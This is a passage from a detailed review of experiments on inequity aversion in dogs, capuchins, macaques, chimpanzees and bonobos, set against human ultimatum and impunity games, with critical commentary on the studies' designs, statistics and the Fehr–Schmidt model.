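The three-treat round had the same payoffs as Fletcher's container experiment with capuchins. The dogs chose the opposite of what the Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts for an animal with any alpha above zero. The shares were different amounts of the same food, so this test is closer to splitting money than the tests with bread and sausage are.

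However, the dogs were alone when they chose, so neither trainer could give them less than a partner again. Horowitz thinks they went to the generous trainer because she might have more to give, having handed out eight treats in all against the fair trainer's four. This explanation fits the other round less well, since the fair trainer had given out more than the other trainer there, and the dogs showed no preference. McGetrick and Range consider the supply of treats a serious confound and don't regard the study as a substantial challenge to the paw results. The study is decent evidence that dogs don't hold a partner's larger share against the person who provided it, at least when they may get treats from that person themselves.

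### A box in the partner's place

After the 2018 review, the Vienna group tested the idea about moving food in *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs’ responses in inequity paradigms* (McGetrick, Peters and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts with the paw task in which a dog is tested alone, gives its paw and gets nothing. The experimenter then lifts a piece of food to the dog's eye level, moves it towards an empty spot on the floor and returns it to the bowl. Because nobody has eaten the food, the dog may conclude that it could still get it, and keep working.

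When a partner is there, the partner eats the food. If the gesture with the food encourages dogs tested alone, they will give the paw more often than they would without reward or encouragement. Researchers who compare sessions with and without a partner will then overestimate how much the partner discourages the subject.

To separate the two explanations, McGetrick and colleagues needed food that went somewhere without another animal eating it. They stood a cardboard box, 60 cm high, in the partner's place and dropped a piece of food through a hole in it on each trial. For a subject that gets nothing, the explanations predict different things:

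| If dogs are responding to | Partner fed | Food goes into box | Food moved to empty place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A partner's better treatment | Quit early | Keep going | Keep going |
| Whether food seems attainable | Quit early | Quit early | Keep going |

The experiment tested each of the three arrangements with and without a reward for the dog, making six conditions. Twenty pet dogs that had never done the paw task went through all six, in sessions of up to 30 trials. For most dogs, the reward was sausage. A session ended early if the dog ignored 11 commands in a row to give its paw or ten to sit. The dogs did each arrangement on a separate day, always with the rewarded session before the unrewarded one.

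The dogs as a group did not show the usual effect. McGetrick and colleagues tested whether the effect of going unrewarded depended on the dog, the box or the empty place, and found no sign that it did (χ² = 0.83, df = 2, p = 0.66). They found no such difference in the number of commands the dogs needed either. As far as they know, this was the first paw study in which a whole sample failed to respond to a fed partner.

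Having found no overall effect, the researchers looked at the ten dogs that had given the paw less often beside a fed partner than beside an empty place. These ten gave the paw about as often with the box as with the fed partner (p = 0.51), and significantly less often with the box than with the empty place (p = 0.008). The attainability explanation predicts this pattern.

The way McGetrick and colleagues chose the ten dogs makes the second comparison much weaker than its p-value suggests. Suppose the partner, the box and the empty place made no difference, and each dog's three counts varied at random. About half the dogs would still have a higher count for the empty place than for the fed partner, and McGetrick and colleagues would select those dogs. Each selected dog would also have a two in three chance of a higher count for the empty place than for the box, because it was picked for a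 high count at the empty place. Eight or more of ten dogs would then favour the empty place over the box 30% of the time. The usual test assumes a one in two chance for each dog, which would produce this result only 5% of the time.

The same selection should have made the box look better than the fed partner, but it didn't. This slightly favours the attainability explanation, though a test with ten dogs could easily miss a real difference. A pilot with 16 other dogs and a different experimenter also found no difference between the partner and the box. It did not include the empty place, so it can't show whether the moving food encourages dogs.

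McGetrick and colleagues could not explain why the full sample behaved differently from earlier ones. Age and sex did not predict which dogs showed the effect. Session order may be part of the explanation. In the 2009 and 2016 studies, the unrewarded session alone always came right after a rewarded session alone, and the recent rewards might have kept the dogs giving the paw. The unrewarded session beside a partner could follow various other sessions. In 2023, every unrewarded session followed a rewarded one in the same arrangement, and the difference between dogs tested alone and dogs tested beside a partner disappeared. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and chance could also account for a null result with 20 dogs.

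McGetrick and colleagues count five earlier studies that replicated the 2009 result, four of which Range co-wrote. Range also co-wrote the two Vienna studies that found no effect, so the group has published null results too. McGetrick and colleagues cite two studies from outside Vienna as finding no inequity aversion in dogs with other tasks. These are Horowitz's experiment and *A comparative test of inequity aversion in domestic dogs* (2021), which compared dogs with dingoes.

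They still think dogs may dislike unequal treatment, and that the empty-place comparison only exaggerates it. They cite the dogs' behaviour after the 2016 sessions, as well as two experiments in which the partner was present but also got nothing. In Range's experiment, the experimenter lifted a piece of food after each paw and put it back in the bowl, which could have encouraged the dogs in the same way as the gesture towards an empty place. The other experiment, by Teresa Romero and colleagues in 2019, tested 14 dogs and found that they gave up sooner when the partner was fed (p = 0.015). A stricter version would keep both dogs present and unrewarded while the experimenter dropped the sausage into the box. The subject would then have the same company and see as much food disappear as when the partner ate it, so any remaining difference would have to come from the partner getting the food.

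## Comparison with a partner or a disappointed expectation

A capuchin that throws away its cucumber while its partner eats a grape could be objecting to getting less than its partner or to getting cucumber when grapes are available. Experimenters usually create both situations at once, so a refusal alone doesn't show which one the monkey minds.

### What each explanation predicts

If animals refuse because of social comparison, they should refuse more often when a partner gets the better food than when an experimenter only shows it to them. Under the rival disappointment hypothesis, animals refuse because they could see a better reward and didn't get it, whether or not another animal did.

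One version of the disappointed-expectation explanation is about food. A monkey that sees a grape expects to get one, and is disappointed with cucumber. The other version is social. *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task* (Engelmann, Clift and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the animal is disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given it something better and didn't. On this account, the animal compares how the experimenter treats it with how she could treat it, and doesn't need to keep track of what anyone else receives.

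Social comparison and social disappointment are hard to tell apart in an ultimatum game, because the proposer both chooses the split and keeps the larger share. In the animal experiments, one individual hands out the food and another gets the better piece, so researchers can remove either one. An empty-cage control like the one in the 2003 capuchin experiment removes the partner, but a person still moves the grape. Engelmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees the poorer food with or without a partner who got the better food, and used either a human or a machine to distribute it. The better food was always in view.

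| Explanation | Human, partner | Human, no partner | Machine, partner | Machine, no partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social comparison | More refusals | Fewer | More refusals | Fewer |
| Food disappointment | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Social disappointment | More refusals | More refusals | Fewer | Fewer |

This design can provide stronger evidence against social comparison than for it. Ritov and colleagues point out that a partner eating a grape may draw the subject's attention to grapes, so disappointment about food could also explain extra refusals beside a partner. If the animals refuse just as often without a partner, there is little reason to think they are comparing their rewards with another animal's.

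### A machine in place of the experimenter

The nine chimpanzees lived at Leipzig Zoo. Each sat at an apparatus that displayed one piece of good food and one of poor food. When the chimpanzee pulled out a tool, the experimenter put one piece on a table behind a window and the other in a trap where nobody could reach it. The chimpanzee then had 30 seconds to push the tool back in, which opened the window. The partner went first and always got the good food, and the subject always got the poor food. In the machine version, the apparatus dropped the food into place and the experimenter stayed outside the room. Each chimpanzee worked with only the human or only the machine, for 48 trials with a partner and 48 without.

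The chimpanzees refused food in 26.1% of trials with the human and 2.4% with the machine. With the human, they refused more often when no partner was present (p < 0.001), the opposite of what social comparison predicts. With the machine, the partner made no difference (p = 0.84). Engelmann and colleagues suggest that watching another chimpanzee eat arouses competition for food and weakens the self-control needed to turn food down.

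Every chimpanzee was tested both with and without a partner, so that comparison is fairly sound. The comparison between human and machine is weaker because it involves different animals. Even if every chimpanzee that faced the human refused more than every chimpanzee that faced the machine, chance would produce that result at least one time in 126 with nine animals in two groups. The p-values below 0.001 that Engelmann and colleagues report for some of these comparisons therefore look too small.

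The chimpanzees could also reject the distribution without losing food, by exchanging the tool for the same poor food at a second apparatus, which a different person stocked. Engelmann and colleagues included this option as another way to express dissatisfaction. If the chimpanzees were disappointed in the experimenter, they might have used it more when she distributed the food. They didn't, which is some evidence against Engelmann and colleagues' explanation.

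The chimpanzees might also have refused in order to get better food from the experimenter, which would be pointless with a machine. Engelmann and colleagues think this unlikely, because the animals hardly ever begged, threw the tool in fewer than 2% of trials and mostly just moved to a corner. That is evidence against open protest, but a chimpanzee that has dealt with keepers all its life could have learned that holding out quietly sometimes works with people, and the experiment can't exclude this.

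Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023), in *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*, repeated the design with 12 monkeys in Göttingen. The monkeys pulled a lever, and a small conveyor belt brought them food. Seven worked with a human who placed the food on the belt, and five with a machine that dropped it there. The researchers added sessions in which the partner got the same poor food as the subject. The table gives the median share of food that the monkeys refused.

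| Distributor | Partner gets better food | No partner | Partner gets the same food |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 16.7% | 25% | Very little |
| Machine | 0% | 4.2% | Very little |

The monkeys refused at least as much without a partner (middle column) as they did under unequal rewards with one, which undermines inequity aversion as an explanation. An experimenter who had run only the sessions with a human distributor and a partner could have reported inequity aversion, because refusals there were more frequent under unequal rewards than under equal ones. In a model without an interaction between distributor and partner, the odds of refusal were about 13 times higher with the human than with the machine (p = 0.003). The interaction was not significant (p = 0.075).

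The results in the last column are a problem for social disappointment too. The monkeys could see the better food and the human could have given it to them, yet they hardly ever refused. Titchener and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may not have thought of the better food as something the human might give, because she never reached for it in those sessions. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result. They also ran these sessions last, with only ten of the monkeys, which may have become used to the poor food by then.

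Other features of the data fit none of the explanations. Monkeys that started with a partner refused a median of 16.7% of the time, while those that started alone refused a median of 0%. This difference is about as large as some of those the experiment was designed to find. One of the partner monkeys, which was used to getting the better food, became extremely difficult to motivate once it got the poor food like the others. This is only an anecdote, but it looks like the frustration effect that Roma and colleagues proposed for capuchins.

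The social disappointment explanation may not extend to dogs. McGetrick and Range argued in 2018 that it can't explain the paw results by itself, because unrewarded dogs kept working longer when they had no partner, even though the same experimenter withheld the food in both cases. The later experiment with a box in the partner's place weakens that comparison.

### Pooling 23 studies

A single experiment with nine or 12 animals can't settle much, so Ritov and colleagues asked researchers for the original trial-by-trial data behind 30 eligible publications. They obtained data from 23 studies covering 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. Twenty of the studies used token exchange. In every trial they analysed, the subject had to do some work and could then accept or refuse a poor reward.

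The statistical models estimate how a condition changes the odds of refusal, meaning the number of refusals divided by the number of acceptances. They allow the usual refusal rate and the effect of the condition to differ between species, studies and animals, so they don't treat trials from the same monkey as independent.

The first model compares trials in which a partner got better food, or the same food for less work, with all other trials. The second compares trials in which a person handled better food or a partner ate it with trials in which neither happened. The third uses only trials in which someone handled or ate better food, and estimates whether having a better-treated partner has an additional effect. Ritov and colleagues preregistered the first model and describe the other two as exploratory.

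The models' estimates are logarithms of odds ratios. For capuchins, the first model's estimate is 0.375, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.294 to 0.979. Raising e to each of these numbers gives an odds ratio of about 1.45, with an interval from 0.75 to 2.66. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The table converts the main estimates the same way.

| Effect on the odds of refusal | All species | Chimpanzees | Capuchins |
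| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner treated better | 1.29 (0.97–1.72) | 0.93 (0.53–1.67) | 1.45 (0.75–2.66) |
| Better food handled or eaten | 1.67 (1.11–2.60) | 1.73 (0.96–3.40) | 2.66 (0.74–10.2) |
| Partner treated better, beyond the presence of better food | 1.00 (0.68–1.41) | 0.92 (0.51–1.89) | 1.39 (0.86–2.29) |

The capuchin data neither show an effect of unequal treatment nor exclude one. If monkeys refused 10% of the time without unequal treatment, an odds ratio of 1.45 would raise this to 14%, with an interval from 8% to 23%. That interval includes the rise from about 10% to 20% that van Wolkenten and colleagues found in 2007. "No evidence" is therefore a fair description for capuchins, but Ritov and colleagues go further in their discussion, writing that their results suggest non-human animals lack this part of human fairness.

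The first model may also understate the effect that earlier researchers reported. Its comparison trials include some where the experimenter held up a grape or put one in an empty cage. If seeing a grape they can't have also makes animals refuse, these trials raise the baseline refusal rate and make the effect of a better-treated partner look smaller.

Across all species, the second model's estimate was 0.513 (p = 0.03), so the odds of refusal were 67% higher when better food was involved. This model also fit the data better than the first by a standard measure. But its "better food" trials include nearly all the trials in which a partner ate the better food, so animals that cared only about the partner would also raise the estimate. The second model therefore can't show on its own that disappointment is the better explanation.

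The third model isolates the partner's effect by comparing refusals when a partner got better food with refusals when the food was merely shown. Its estimate for all species was −0.001 (p = 0.99). If animals refused 20% of the time when the food was merely shown, the interval would allow a refusal rate between 14% and 26% when a partner got it. A small average effect of the partner is still possible, but a large one is unlikely. Ritov and colleagues cite studies in which people showed this extra effect under equivalent procedures, so the method can apparently detect social comparison where it exists.

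Disappointment isn't well established in capuchins either, since the interval for their odds ratio of 2.66 runs from below 1 to about 10. Smith, Lambert and Seed (2026), in *Quantifying 'surprise' in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus apella)*, tried to disappoint 19 of them directly. They dropped a piece of food into a small tower that looked hollow, caught it on a hidden shelf, and lifted the tower to reveal food they had put there beforehand. In one trial, a monkey saw its favourite food go in, usually a raisin, and found maize. Four monkeys left the maize uneaten after this switch, compared with six when they had seen maize go in. The switch did not make refusals more common or slow the monkeys' eating.

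A single bad surprise may not be enough to frustrate a monkey, and Smith and colleagues suggest that future studies build stronger expectations. The monkeys didn't spend more time digging in the wood shavings after a switch, so they may not have been surprised. A capuchin in the token exchange task, by contrast, might see its partner get 25 grapes in a session.

### What the pooled data leave out

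The meta-analysis includes no dog studies, because Ritov and colleagues needed a yes-or-no result from each trial and dog experiments generally produce a count. They also left out tasks in which animals choose between distributions or between experimenters, such as Fletcher's task with containers and Horowitz's with two trainers.

Tasks in which animals work together are missing too, though a sense of fairness should be most useful there. *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game* (2021) describes one such task, after which macaques showed more stress and aggression if they had received the smaller share than if both had received equal shares. They reacted the same way to a larger share as to an equal one. The researchers could not rule out that the macaques had expected the larger reward because they could see it.

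Ritov and colleagues planned to test whether animals object only when they have worked for their food, as many researchers believe. Only one study in their data had both equal and unequal conditions without work, so they dropped that analysis. They also lacked the information to test whether animals refuse because they had recently received something better.

They also did not test whether the effect depends on age, sex, personality, how long the animals have lived together or how they sit. Hunger and the contrast between the two foods could also matter, and Schweinfurth and Call propose a feeding explanation of this kind for capuchins. Ritov and colleagues reply that hunger or a weak contrast should also suppress disappointment, yet they found signs of it. This is a good answer for those two factors but a weaker one for familiarity with the partner, which could plausibly affect social comparison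 without changing disappointment.

Missing studies are a smaller worry. Ritov and colleagues could not get data from seven eligible studies, but only one of those had reported inequity aversion.

No formal rebuttal of the meta-analysis seems to have appeared. Brosnan (2023) had already argued the opposing view in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, which maintains that individuals of some other species respond negatively when a partner gets a better outcome. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* (2025), a study of capuchins, takes a middle position. It contrasts the consistent evidence that capuchins return favours when sharing food with the variable results on inequity, which seem to depend partly on minor details of the experiment or housing.

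### Bonobos

The strongest recent evidence for social comparison comes from six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) first gave them a token exchange task in which both foods stayed in view. They combined the results with those of an earlier experiment at the same zoo, for a total of nine bonobos. A bonobo's odds of returning the token were 3.25 times higher when its partner got the same food than when its partner got a grape (p < 0.001).

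Ritov and colleagues list the earlier bonobo data as a negative result, but Radovanović and colleagues found a clear effect when they analysed those data separately. Part of the reason may be that their model gives each bonobo its own overall refusal rate but assumes unequal food affects all of them equally. That assumption tends to produce small p-values when a few animals supply many trials. Refusals were also rare, with 57 in 1,138 new trials.

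The experimenter picked up grapes only in the unequal condition, so the first experiment can't separate social comparison from disappointment. In the second experiment, Radovanović and colleagues repeated the chimpanzee design with human and machine distributors. The bonobos refused most when the machine distributed the food and a partner got the better piece. The odds of refusal were then about 19 times higher than when the machine distributed the food without a partner (p = 0.002). No human was in the room, so disappointment in a human can't explain this difference.

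However, the partner did not have this effect when a human distributed the food, although social comparison predicts that it should. In the first experiment, the partner did have an effect even though a human handed out the food. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for the difference. Food disappointment also remains a possible explanation if watching a partner eat the better food leads a bonobo to expect some.

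Only three bonobos worked with the machine, and all three had their partner sessions first. This was because the researchers had to repeat the sessions without a partner, after the machine had failed to show which food would go to the empty side. The order probably did not create the effect, since refusals generally became more common as sessions went on, which should have led to more refusals in the repeated sessions. The original sessions without a partner had also given similar results. But with three animals, one or two unusual individuals could produce the whole pattern.

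In the token task, bonobos objected less to unequal food when paired with a partner they often groomed. This would be hard to explain if they were reacting only to the food or the experimenter. Radovanović and colleagues warn that the estimate of this effect was unstable, and their simulations detected an effect of that size only 28% of the time.

In the Max Planck Society's press release *Bonobos react negatively to inequity*, Radovanović says that the reactions "reflected a genuine aversion to unequal treatment". The paper more cautiously describes the second experiment as "only partially consistent" with that explanation.

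### Which species should object

Much of this research started from the cooperation hypothesis, which holds that inequity aversion evolved in species that regularly cooperate with non-relatives. An animal that notices it is getting less than its partner can leave and find a better one. Capuchins and chimpanzees cooperate with non-relatives, and some studies have found that they refuse unequal food. Titchener and colleagues name orangutans, squirrel monkeys and cleaner fish as species that share little with others and don't refuse unequal food.

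Ritov and colleagues object that the hypothesis doesn't specify how much cooperation is enough. For example, gorillas cooperate with non-relatives but showed no inequity aversion. Other researchers counted this in favour of the hypothesis because gorillas cooperate less than chimpanzees. The hypothesis also grew out of some of the experiments now used as evidence for it.

To give the hypothesis a better chance, Ritov and colleagues ran their first model on only the species that at least one study had reported as inequity averse, all of which are cooperative. The odds ratio was 1.22, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.77, which does not support the hypothesis. However, an average over eight species could hide an effect in one or two of them.

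Bonobos and chimpanzees are close relatives and both cooperate a great deal, so if only bonobos object to unequal food, the hypothesis can't explain the difference by cooperation alone. In an experiment by Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2017), nine chimpanzees tried to get as much as they could for themselves and behaved the same way in social and non-social situations, while young children reacted to unequal shares only in social situations. Radovanović and colleagues suggest that bonobos may be more sensitive to inequity than chimpanzees because they are more tolerant, or that both species react in some groups but not in others.

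Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025), in *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, propose instead that our ancestors first had expectations about how particular companions should treat them, and that these later developed into expectations of fairness. Social disappointment in chimpanzees and macaques would be an example of the older kind. To test whether the relationship matters, Titchener and colleagues suggest having a familiar, generous experimenter hand out the poor food in some sessions and a stranger in others. If the monkeys' refusals depend on what they expect from a particular person, they should refuse more often when the generous experimenter offers the food.

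## What a refusal changes for each party

A capuchin that refuses its cucumber gets nothing while its partner keeps the grape, so the gap between them grows. Even if capuchins compare their food with a partner's, it isn't obvious why a dislike of having less would make them refuse. In this respect the token exchange task is much closer to the impunity game than to the ultimatum game, where a rejection can equalize the payoffs or punish the proposer.

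### The payoffs

Suppose cucumber is worth 1 to the monkey and a grape 3, and the monkey has an alpha of 1. If the monkey accepts the cucumber, it is 2 behind its partner, and the Fehr–Schmidt formula gives it a utility of 1 − 2 = −1. If it refuses, it has nothing and is 3 behind, so its utility is 0 − 3 = −3. These values are invented, but refusing lowers the monkey's utility under any others that put the grape above the cucumber.

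More generally, let L be the low reward and H the high one:

accept: L − α(H − L)

refuse: 0 − αH

accept minus refuse: L + αL = L(1 + α)

Accepting is better than refusing by L(1 + α), however good the partner's food is. This amount is positive for any food the monkey values, so the formula predicts that a capuchin never refuses such food. A more envious monkey has even more reason to accept, because the cucumber narrows the gap between its reward and its partner's.

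Handing over a token also takes some effort, which the formula leaves out. But the monkeys in the 2003 experiment nearly always traded for cucumber when their partner got cucumber too, so the effort evidently mattered less to them than the food.

When a dog gets no reward for giving its paw, L is zero and its two choices differ only in the effort, e. Giving the paw yields −e − αH and refusing yields −αH. Refusing is better by e for any α, with or without a partner, so the formula can't explain why dogs have quit sooner beside a fed partner than alone.

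The table compares these cases with that of a person offered 2 out of 10. Alpha is 1 in every case, and the partner dog's bread is valued at 1.

| Situation | Accept or work | Refuse | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capuchin offered cucumber, partner gets grape | −1 | −3 | Accept |
| Person offered 2 of 10, ultimatum game | −4 | 0 | Refuse |
| Person offered 2 of 10, impunity game | −4 | −8 | Accept |
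| Dog unpaid, partner gets bread | −1 − e | −1 | Refuse |

The 2009 paw task complicates the last row because the experimenter ended the session once the subject stopped responding, so quitting also cut off the partner's bread. A dog that knew this and disliked having less than its partner would have had a reason to quit that it lacked when alone. But it could have learned this only by quitting, and by then the session was over.

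Most animal experiments give the subject no such power. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* (Oberliessen and Kalenscher, 2019) lists 38 sets of results and classes 18 of them as resembling only the impunity game. In another 13, the animal chose between reward distributions, usually without giving anything up.

### The objections of 2004

Joseph Henrich, who had run ultimatum games in small-scale societies, responded to the capuchin experiment soon after it appeared, in *Inequity Aversion in Capuchins?* (2004). According to Fletcher's summary, he argued that monkeys behaving like people in the ultimatum game should have accepted the cucumber, because accepting it reduces the inequality.

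Clive Wynne raised a separate objection in the same year, noting that monkeys also refused when the grape lay in an empty place. He argued that there can be no inequity if nobody is receiving anything better. Henrich's objection would still apply even if the monkeys were comparing themselves with a partner.

Brosnan and de Waal agreed in their reply that the monkeys could not change the division. They had wanted to know whether capuchins would "at least recognize inequality if subjected to it". They distinguished three abilities that might have preceded human inequity aversion: noticing that rewards and efforts differ, reacting when another individual gets more for the same task, and sacrificing something to change what another gets. Their experiment mainly concerned the second. They relied on their reanalysis of the trends across trials to answer Wynne.

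Brosnan and de Waal also defended the comparison with people. The Machiguenga of Peru made the lowest average offers in a cross-cultural study, at 26% of the sum, and the two researchers thought even this was too generous for completely selfish individuals with no idea of fairness. But a selfish proposer who feared rejection might offer that much.

The reply is a fair but incomplete answer to Henrich. An animal can notice that it is getting less and object without being able to do anything about it. But Brosnan and de Waal had taken their definition of inequity aversion from Fehr and Schmidt, whose subjects give up some payoff to make the outcome more equal. A capuchin that throws away its cucumber also gives up payoff, but it makes the outcome less equal. Its refusal may still be a negative response to receiving less, but no value of alpha can produce it, so something else has to explain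 why an animal that recognizes inequality would make it worse.

### People who refuse without punishing anyone

People also reject unfair offers in the impunity game, where the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) reports a series of experiments in which 30 to 40% of responders did so, compared with 60 to 70% in the ultimatum game. The rate in the impunity game was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection, so those responders could not have been trying to send a message.

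They might still have cared what the experimenters thought of them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) tried to remove this motive in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, a study of 427 students in Hefei, China. Each student took an envelope containing cash and an offer into a cubicle, and either pocketed the money or left it in the envelope. The students believed that the offers came from real proposers, but the researchers had written them. An experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched some students, while others were alone and dropped the sealed envelope into a ballot box. The table shows how often the 355 students who were offered 2 yuan out of 10 refused.

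| | Proposer would learn of the choice | Proposer would not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimenter watching | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Student alone | 52.6% | 31.3% |

Any audience roughly doubled the rejection rate. But nearly a third of the students gave up the money even when nobody could know about it. Ma and colleagues attribute these private refusals to negative emotions such as anger.

Anger at a small share can't explain all these rejections. The students also marked on a sheet which other offers they would accept, with no money at stake. In the fully private condition, 35.9% rejected 2 yuan out of 10, but 7.6% rejected an even split and 26.1% rejected 9 yuan. Some students may have been careless or confused, or may have disliked taking too much.

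Impunity results also vary widely between experiments. The experiment described in the opening section found a rejection rate of just 6.5%. In *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* (2015), people responded to splits of 50 yuan ranging from even to 45:5. They rejected offers of 15 yuan or less significantly more often in the ultimatum game than in the impunity game.

These results weaken Henrich's objection. The formula predicts that people will never refuse in an impunity game either, but some do. In *Evolution of responses to (un)fairness*, Brosnan and de Waal (2014) use these refusals to defend the animal experiments. They put the human refusal rate in the impunity game at about half the rate in the ultimatum game, which they consider close to how animals behave.

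A person who refuses an offer in an impunity game is refusing someone who chose the split and kept the larger part, but the capuchin's partner chose nothing. If the monkey is also reacting to bad treatment, it is presumably reacting to the experimenter, who decided which food to hand over. The human results therefore fit the social disappointment explanation at least as well as one based on comparison with the partner.

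### Protest and new partners

Brosnan and de Waal also suggest that refusing may benefit an animal outside the laboratory, by winning it a larger share next time or leading it to a better partner. In the experiment, an animal that refuses still loses the reward but has no chance of gaining these benefits.

A monkey could have this motive without minding inequality at all. With the values above and an alpha of zero, refusing a cucumber loses the monkey 1, and getting a grape instead of a cucumber gains it 2. One refusal is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a grape by at least 5 percentage points on each of the next ten trials. A monkey that refused for this reason would be bargaining for itself, and its partner's grape would matter only as a sign that better food was available.

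Refusing never got a monkey a grape in the experiments, yet in both the 2003 and 2007 studies, monkeys refused more often over time when their partner was getting grapes. If refusing were a tactic, it should have become rarer as it kept failing. The monkeys may have learned from their keepers that persistence works, but growing frustration would explain the trend more simply.

If the idea about changing partners is right, animals that can't easily replace a partner should tolerate unequal rewards, since protesting would gain them little. Brosnan and de Waal report that marmosets and tamarins, which depend on family members to help raise their young, did not object to a smaller reward, and neither did owl monkeys, which live in pairs. Chimpanzees that had lived together for more than 30 years also objected far less than others. But Oberliessen and Kalenscher count a 2009 study of tamarins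 as evidence for inequity aversion, so the two reviews disagree about one of the few species that could test the idea.

Refusals in the animal tasks do have one advantage as evidence, because spite can't motivate a refusal that leaves the partner's food untouched. McGetrick and Range point out that a responder in the ultimatum game may reject an offer out of spite, to make the proposer worse off.

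### Refusals that leave both with nothing

Capuchins have also faced tasks in which refusing would remove the inequality. In the 2010 pulling experiment, if cucumber is worth 1 and a grape 3, pulling yields 1 − 2α and not pulling yields 0, because neither monkey gets food. The formula predicts that any monkey with an α above one half will refuse. But the partner's grape did not stop the monkeys from pulling, and the 2015 task modelled on experiments with children showed no effect of a partner either.

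In some experiments, capuchins refused unequal food even though refusing widened the gap. In these two, they accepted it even though refusing would have closed the gap. The formula predicts the opposite. Differences in the monkeys and procedures may explain part of the contrast, but a preference for equal outcomes seems unlikely to produce it.

Neither task is a full ultimatum game, because no other monkey proposes the split. Of the 17 capuchin studies that Schweinfurth and Call survey, 15 use token exchange, pulling or free food. In the dog experiments described earlier, a person always decided who got what. But researchers have run games with both a proposer and a responder in apes.

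Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, tested 11 chimpanzees in Leipzig. The proposer chose between two trays, each holding one dish of raisins for the proposer and another for the responder, and pulled the chosen tray halfway towards the cages. This brought a rod within the responder's reach. If the responder pulled the rod, both could eat. If it did nothing for a minute, the experimenter removed all the food.

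One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder (8/2), and the split on the other varied. The percentages in the table are shares of the offers that proposers made.

| Other tray | Proposer chose 8/2 | 8/2 rejected | Other offer rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5/5 | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| 2/8 | 87% | 7% | 0% |
| 8/2 | 100% | 11% | Same offer |
| 10/0 | 54% | 14% | 44% |

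Over the four games, chimpanzee responders rejected 15 of 166 offers of 8/2, or 9%. Accepting such an offer yields 2 − 6α, so a responder with an α above one third should reject it. In Fehr and Schmidt's mix of people, 70% have an α above that. In a human version of the same four games, people rejected 8/2 most often when the proposer could have offered an even split and hardly ever when the alternative was 10/0. The chimpanzees showed a slight trend in the other direction (p = 0.069).

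The chimpanzees also stayed calm, throwing tantrums or showing other signs of agitation in fewer than 2% of trials, all involving one animal. The same chimpanzees had reacted this way 40% of the time in an earlier experiment in which they had food taken from them.

The responses to the 10/0 offers raise a doubt about all these figures. A responder gains nothing by accepting one, and any dislike of having less should make it refuse, yet the chimpanzees accepted 56% of them. Jensen and colleagues tested whether the chimpanzees could hold back from pulling a rod that brought them no food, and the animals did so about 64% of the time. Some acceptances may therefore have been habit. But the chimpanzees rejected 10/0 far more often than offers that gave them something, so the offer did affect their choices.

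In *Theft in an ultimatum game* (2012), Kaiser, Jensen, Call and Tomasello tested bonobos as well as chimpanzees in another version of the game. The two species behaved similarly, and responders accepted almost every offer, according to later papers by other researchers.

### Whether the responders knew they could refuse

Proctor, Williamson, de Waal and Brosnan (2013) thought the apparatus had hidden the apes' sense of fairness, so in *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game* they replaced the trays with tokens. One token stood for an even split of six banana slices, and the other for five slices to the proposer and one to the responder. The proposer chose a token and passed it through the mesh to the responder, who could return it to the experimenter for the food. If the responder kept it for 30 seconds, neither would get anything.

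Six chimpanzees worked in three pairs, and one pair swapped roles, which made four proposers. With a passive partner, the proposers chose the even split 0 to 17% of the time. When the responder had to return the token, they chose it 58 to 92% of the time. Proctor and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees, like people, share more when the other party can affect the outcome.

No responder refused, even though proposers offered the 5:1 split in about 27 of 96 trials, going by the paper's percentages. Under the formula, any responder with an alpha above one quarter should have refused that split by keeping the token. Proctor and colleagues had not taught the responders that they could refuse. Nor had they taught this to the 20 children, aged two to seven, who played a version with stickers and also never refused.

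Henrich and Silk (2013), in *Interpretative problems with chimpanzee ultimatum game*, argued that this undermined the whole result. If the responders didn't know that they could refuse, it would be odd for the proposers to know it and adjust their offers. The extra step of passing the token might have confused the proposers and pushed their choices towards a random 50:50, or they might have been reluctant to hand the more valuable token to another chimpanzee. Henrich and Silk added that only one of the three distinct pairs made offers that differed from chance.

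The evidence for that pair also comes mostly from one animal. Proctor and colleagues report a significant preference for the even split in both proposers, but one chose it in about 17 of 24 trials, which gives p = 0.06 on a two-tailed test. The other chose it in 22 of 24, far too often for confusion alone to explain, though reluctance to give up the better token could explain it.

Proctor and colleagues reply that people in ultimatum games also make generous offers without having had an offer rejected. They add that one responder spat water at the proposer or hit the mesh five times, which might have acted as a warning. But they found no significant link between such threats and the offers.

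Their criticism of the earlier experiments is stronger on how responders refused. The apes had to sit still in front of food, whereas people normally state their refusal. When Smith and Silberberg made people wait a minute to refuse in a repeated, face-to-face game, they accepted most offers, as the apes had. But Proctor's chimpanzees also had to refuse by doing nothing, for 30 seconds. The low rejection rates in all three experiments are therefore not directly comparable with the usual human figures.

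### Apes with something else to take

*Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano, 2021) gave responders a more natural way to refuse. Six chimpanzees and three bonobos played in pairs. In half of the sessions, the responder could slide a door one way to accept the proposer's offer or the other way to take a separate reward. Taking this reward, which economists call an outside option, left the proposer with nothing. In the other half, the compartment for the separate reward was empty.

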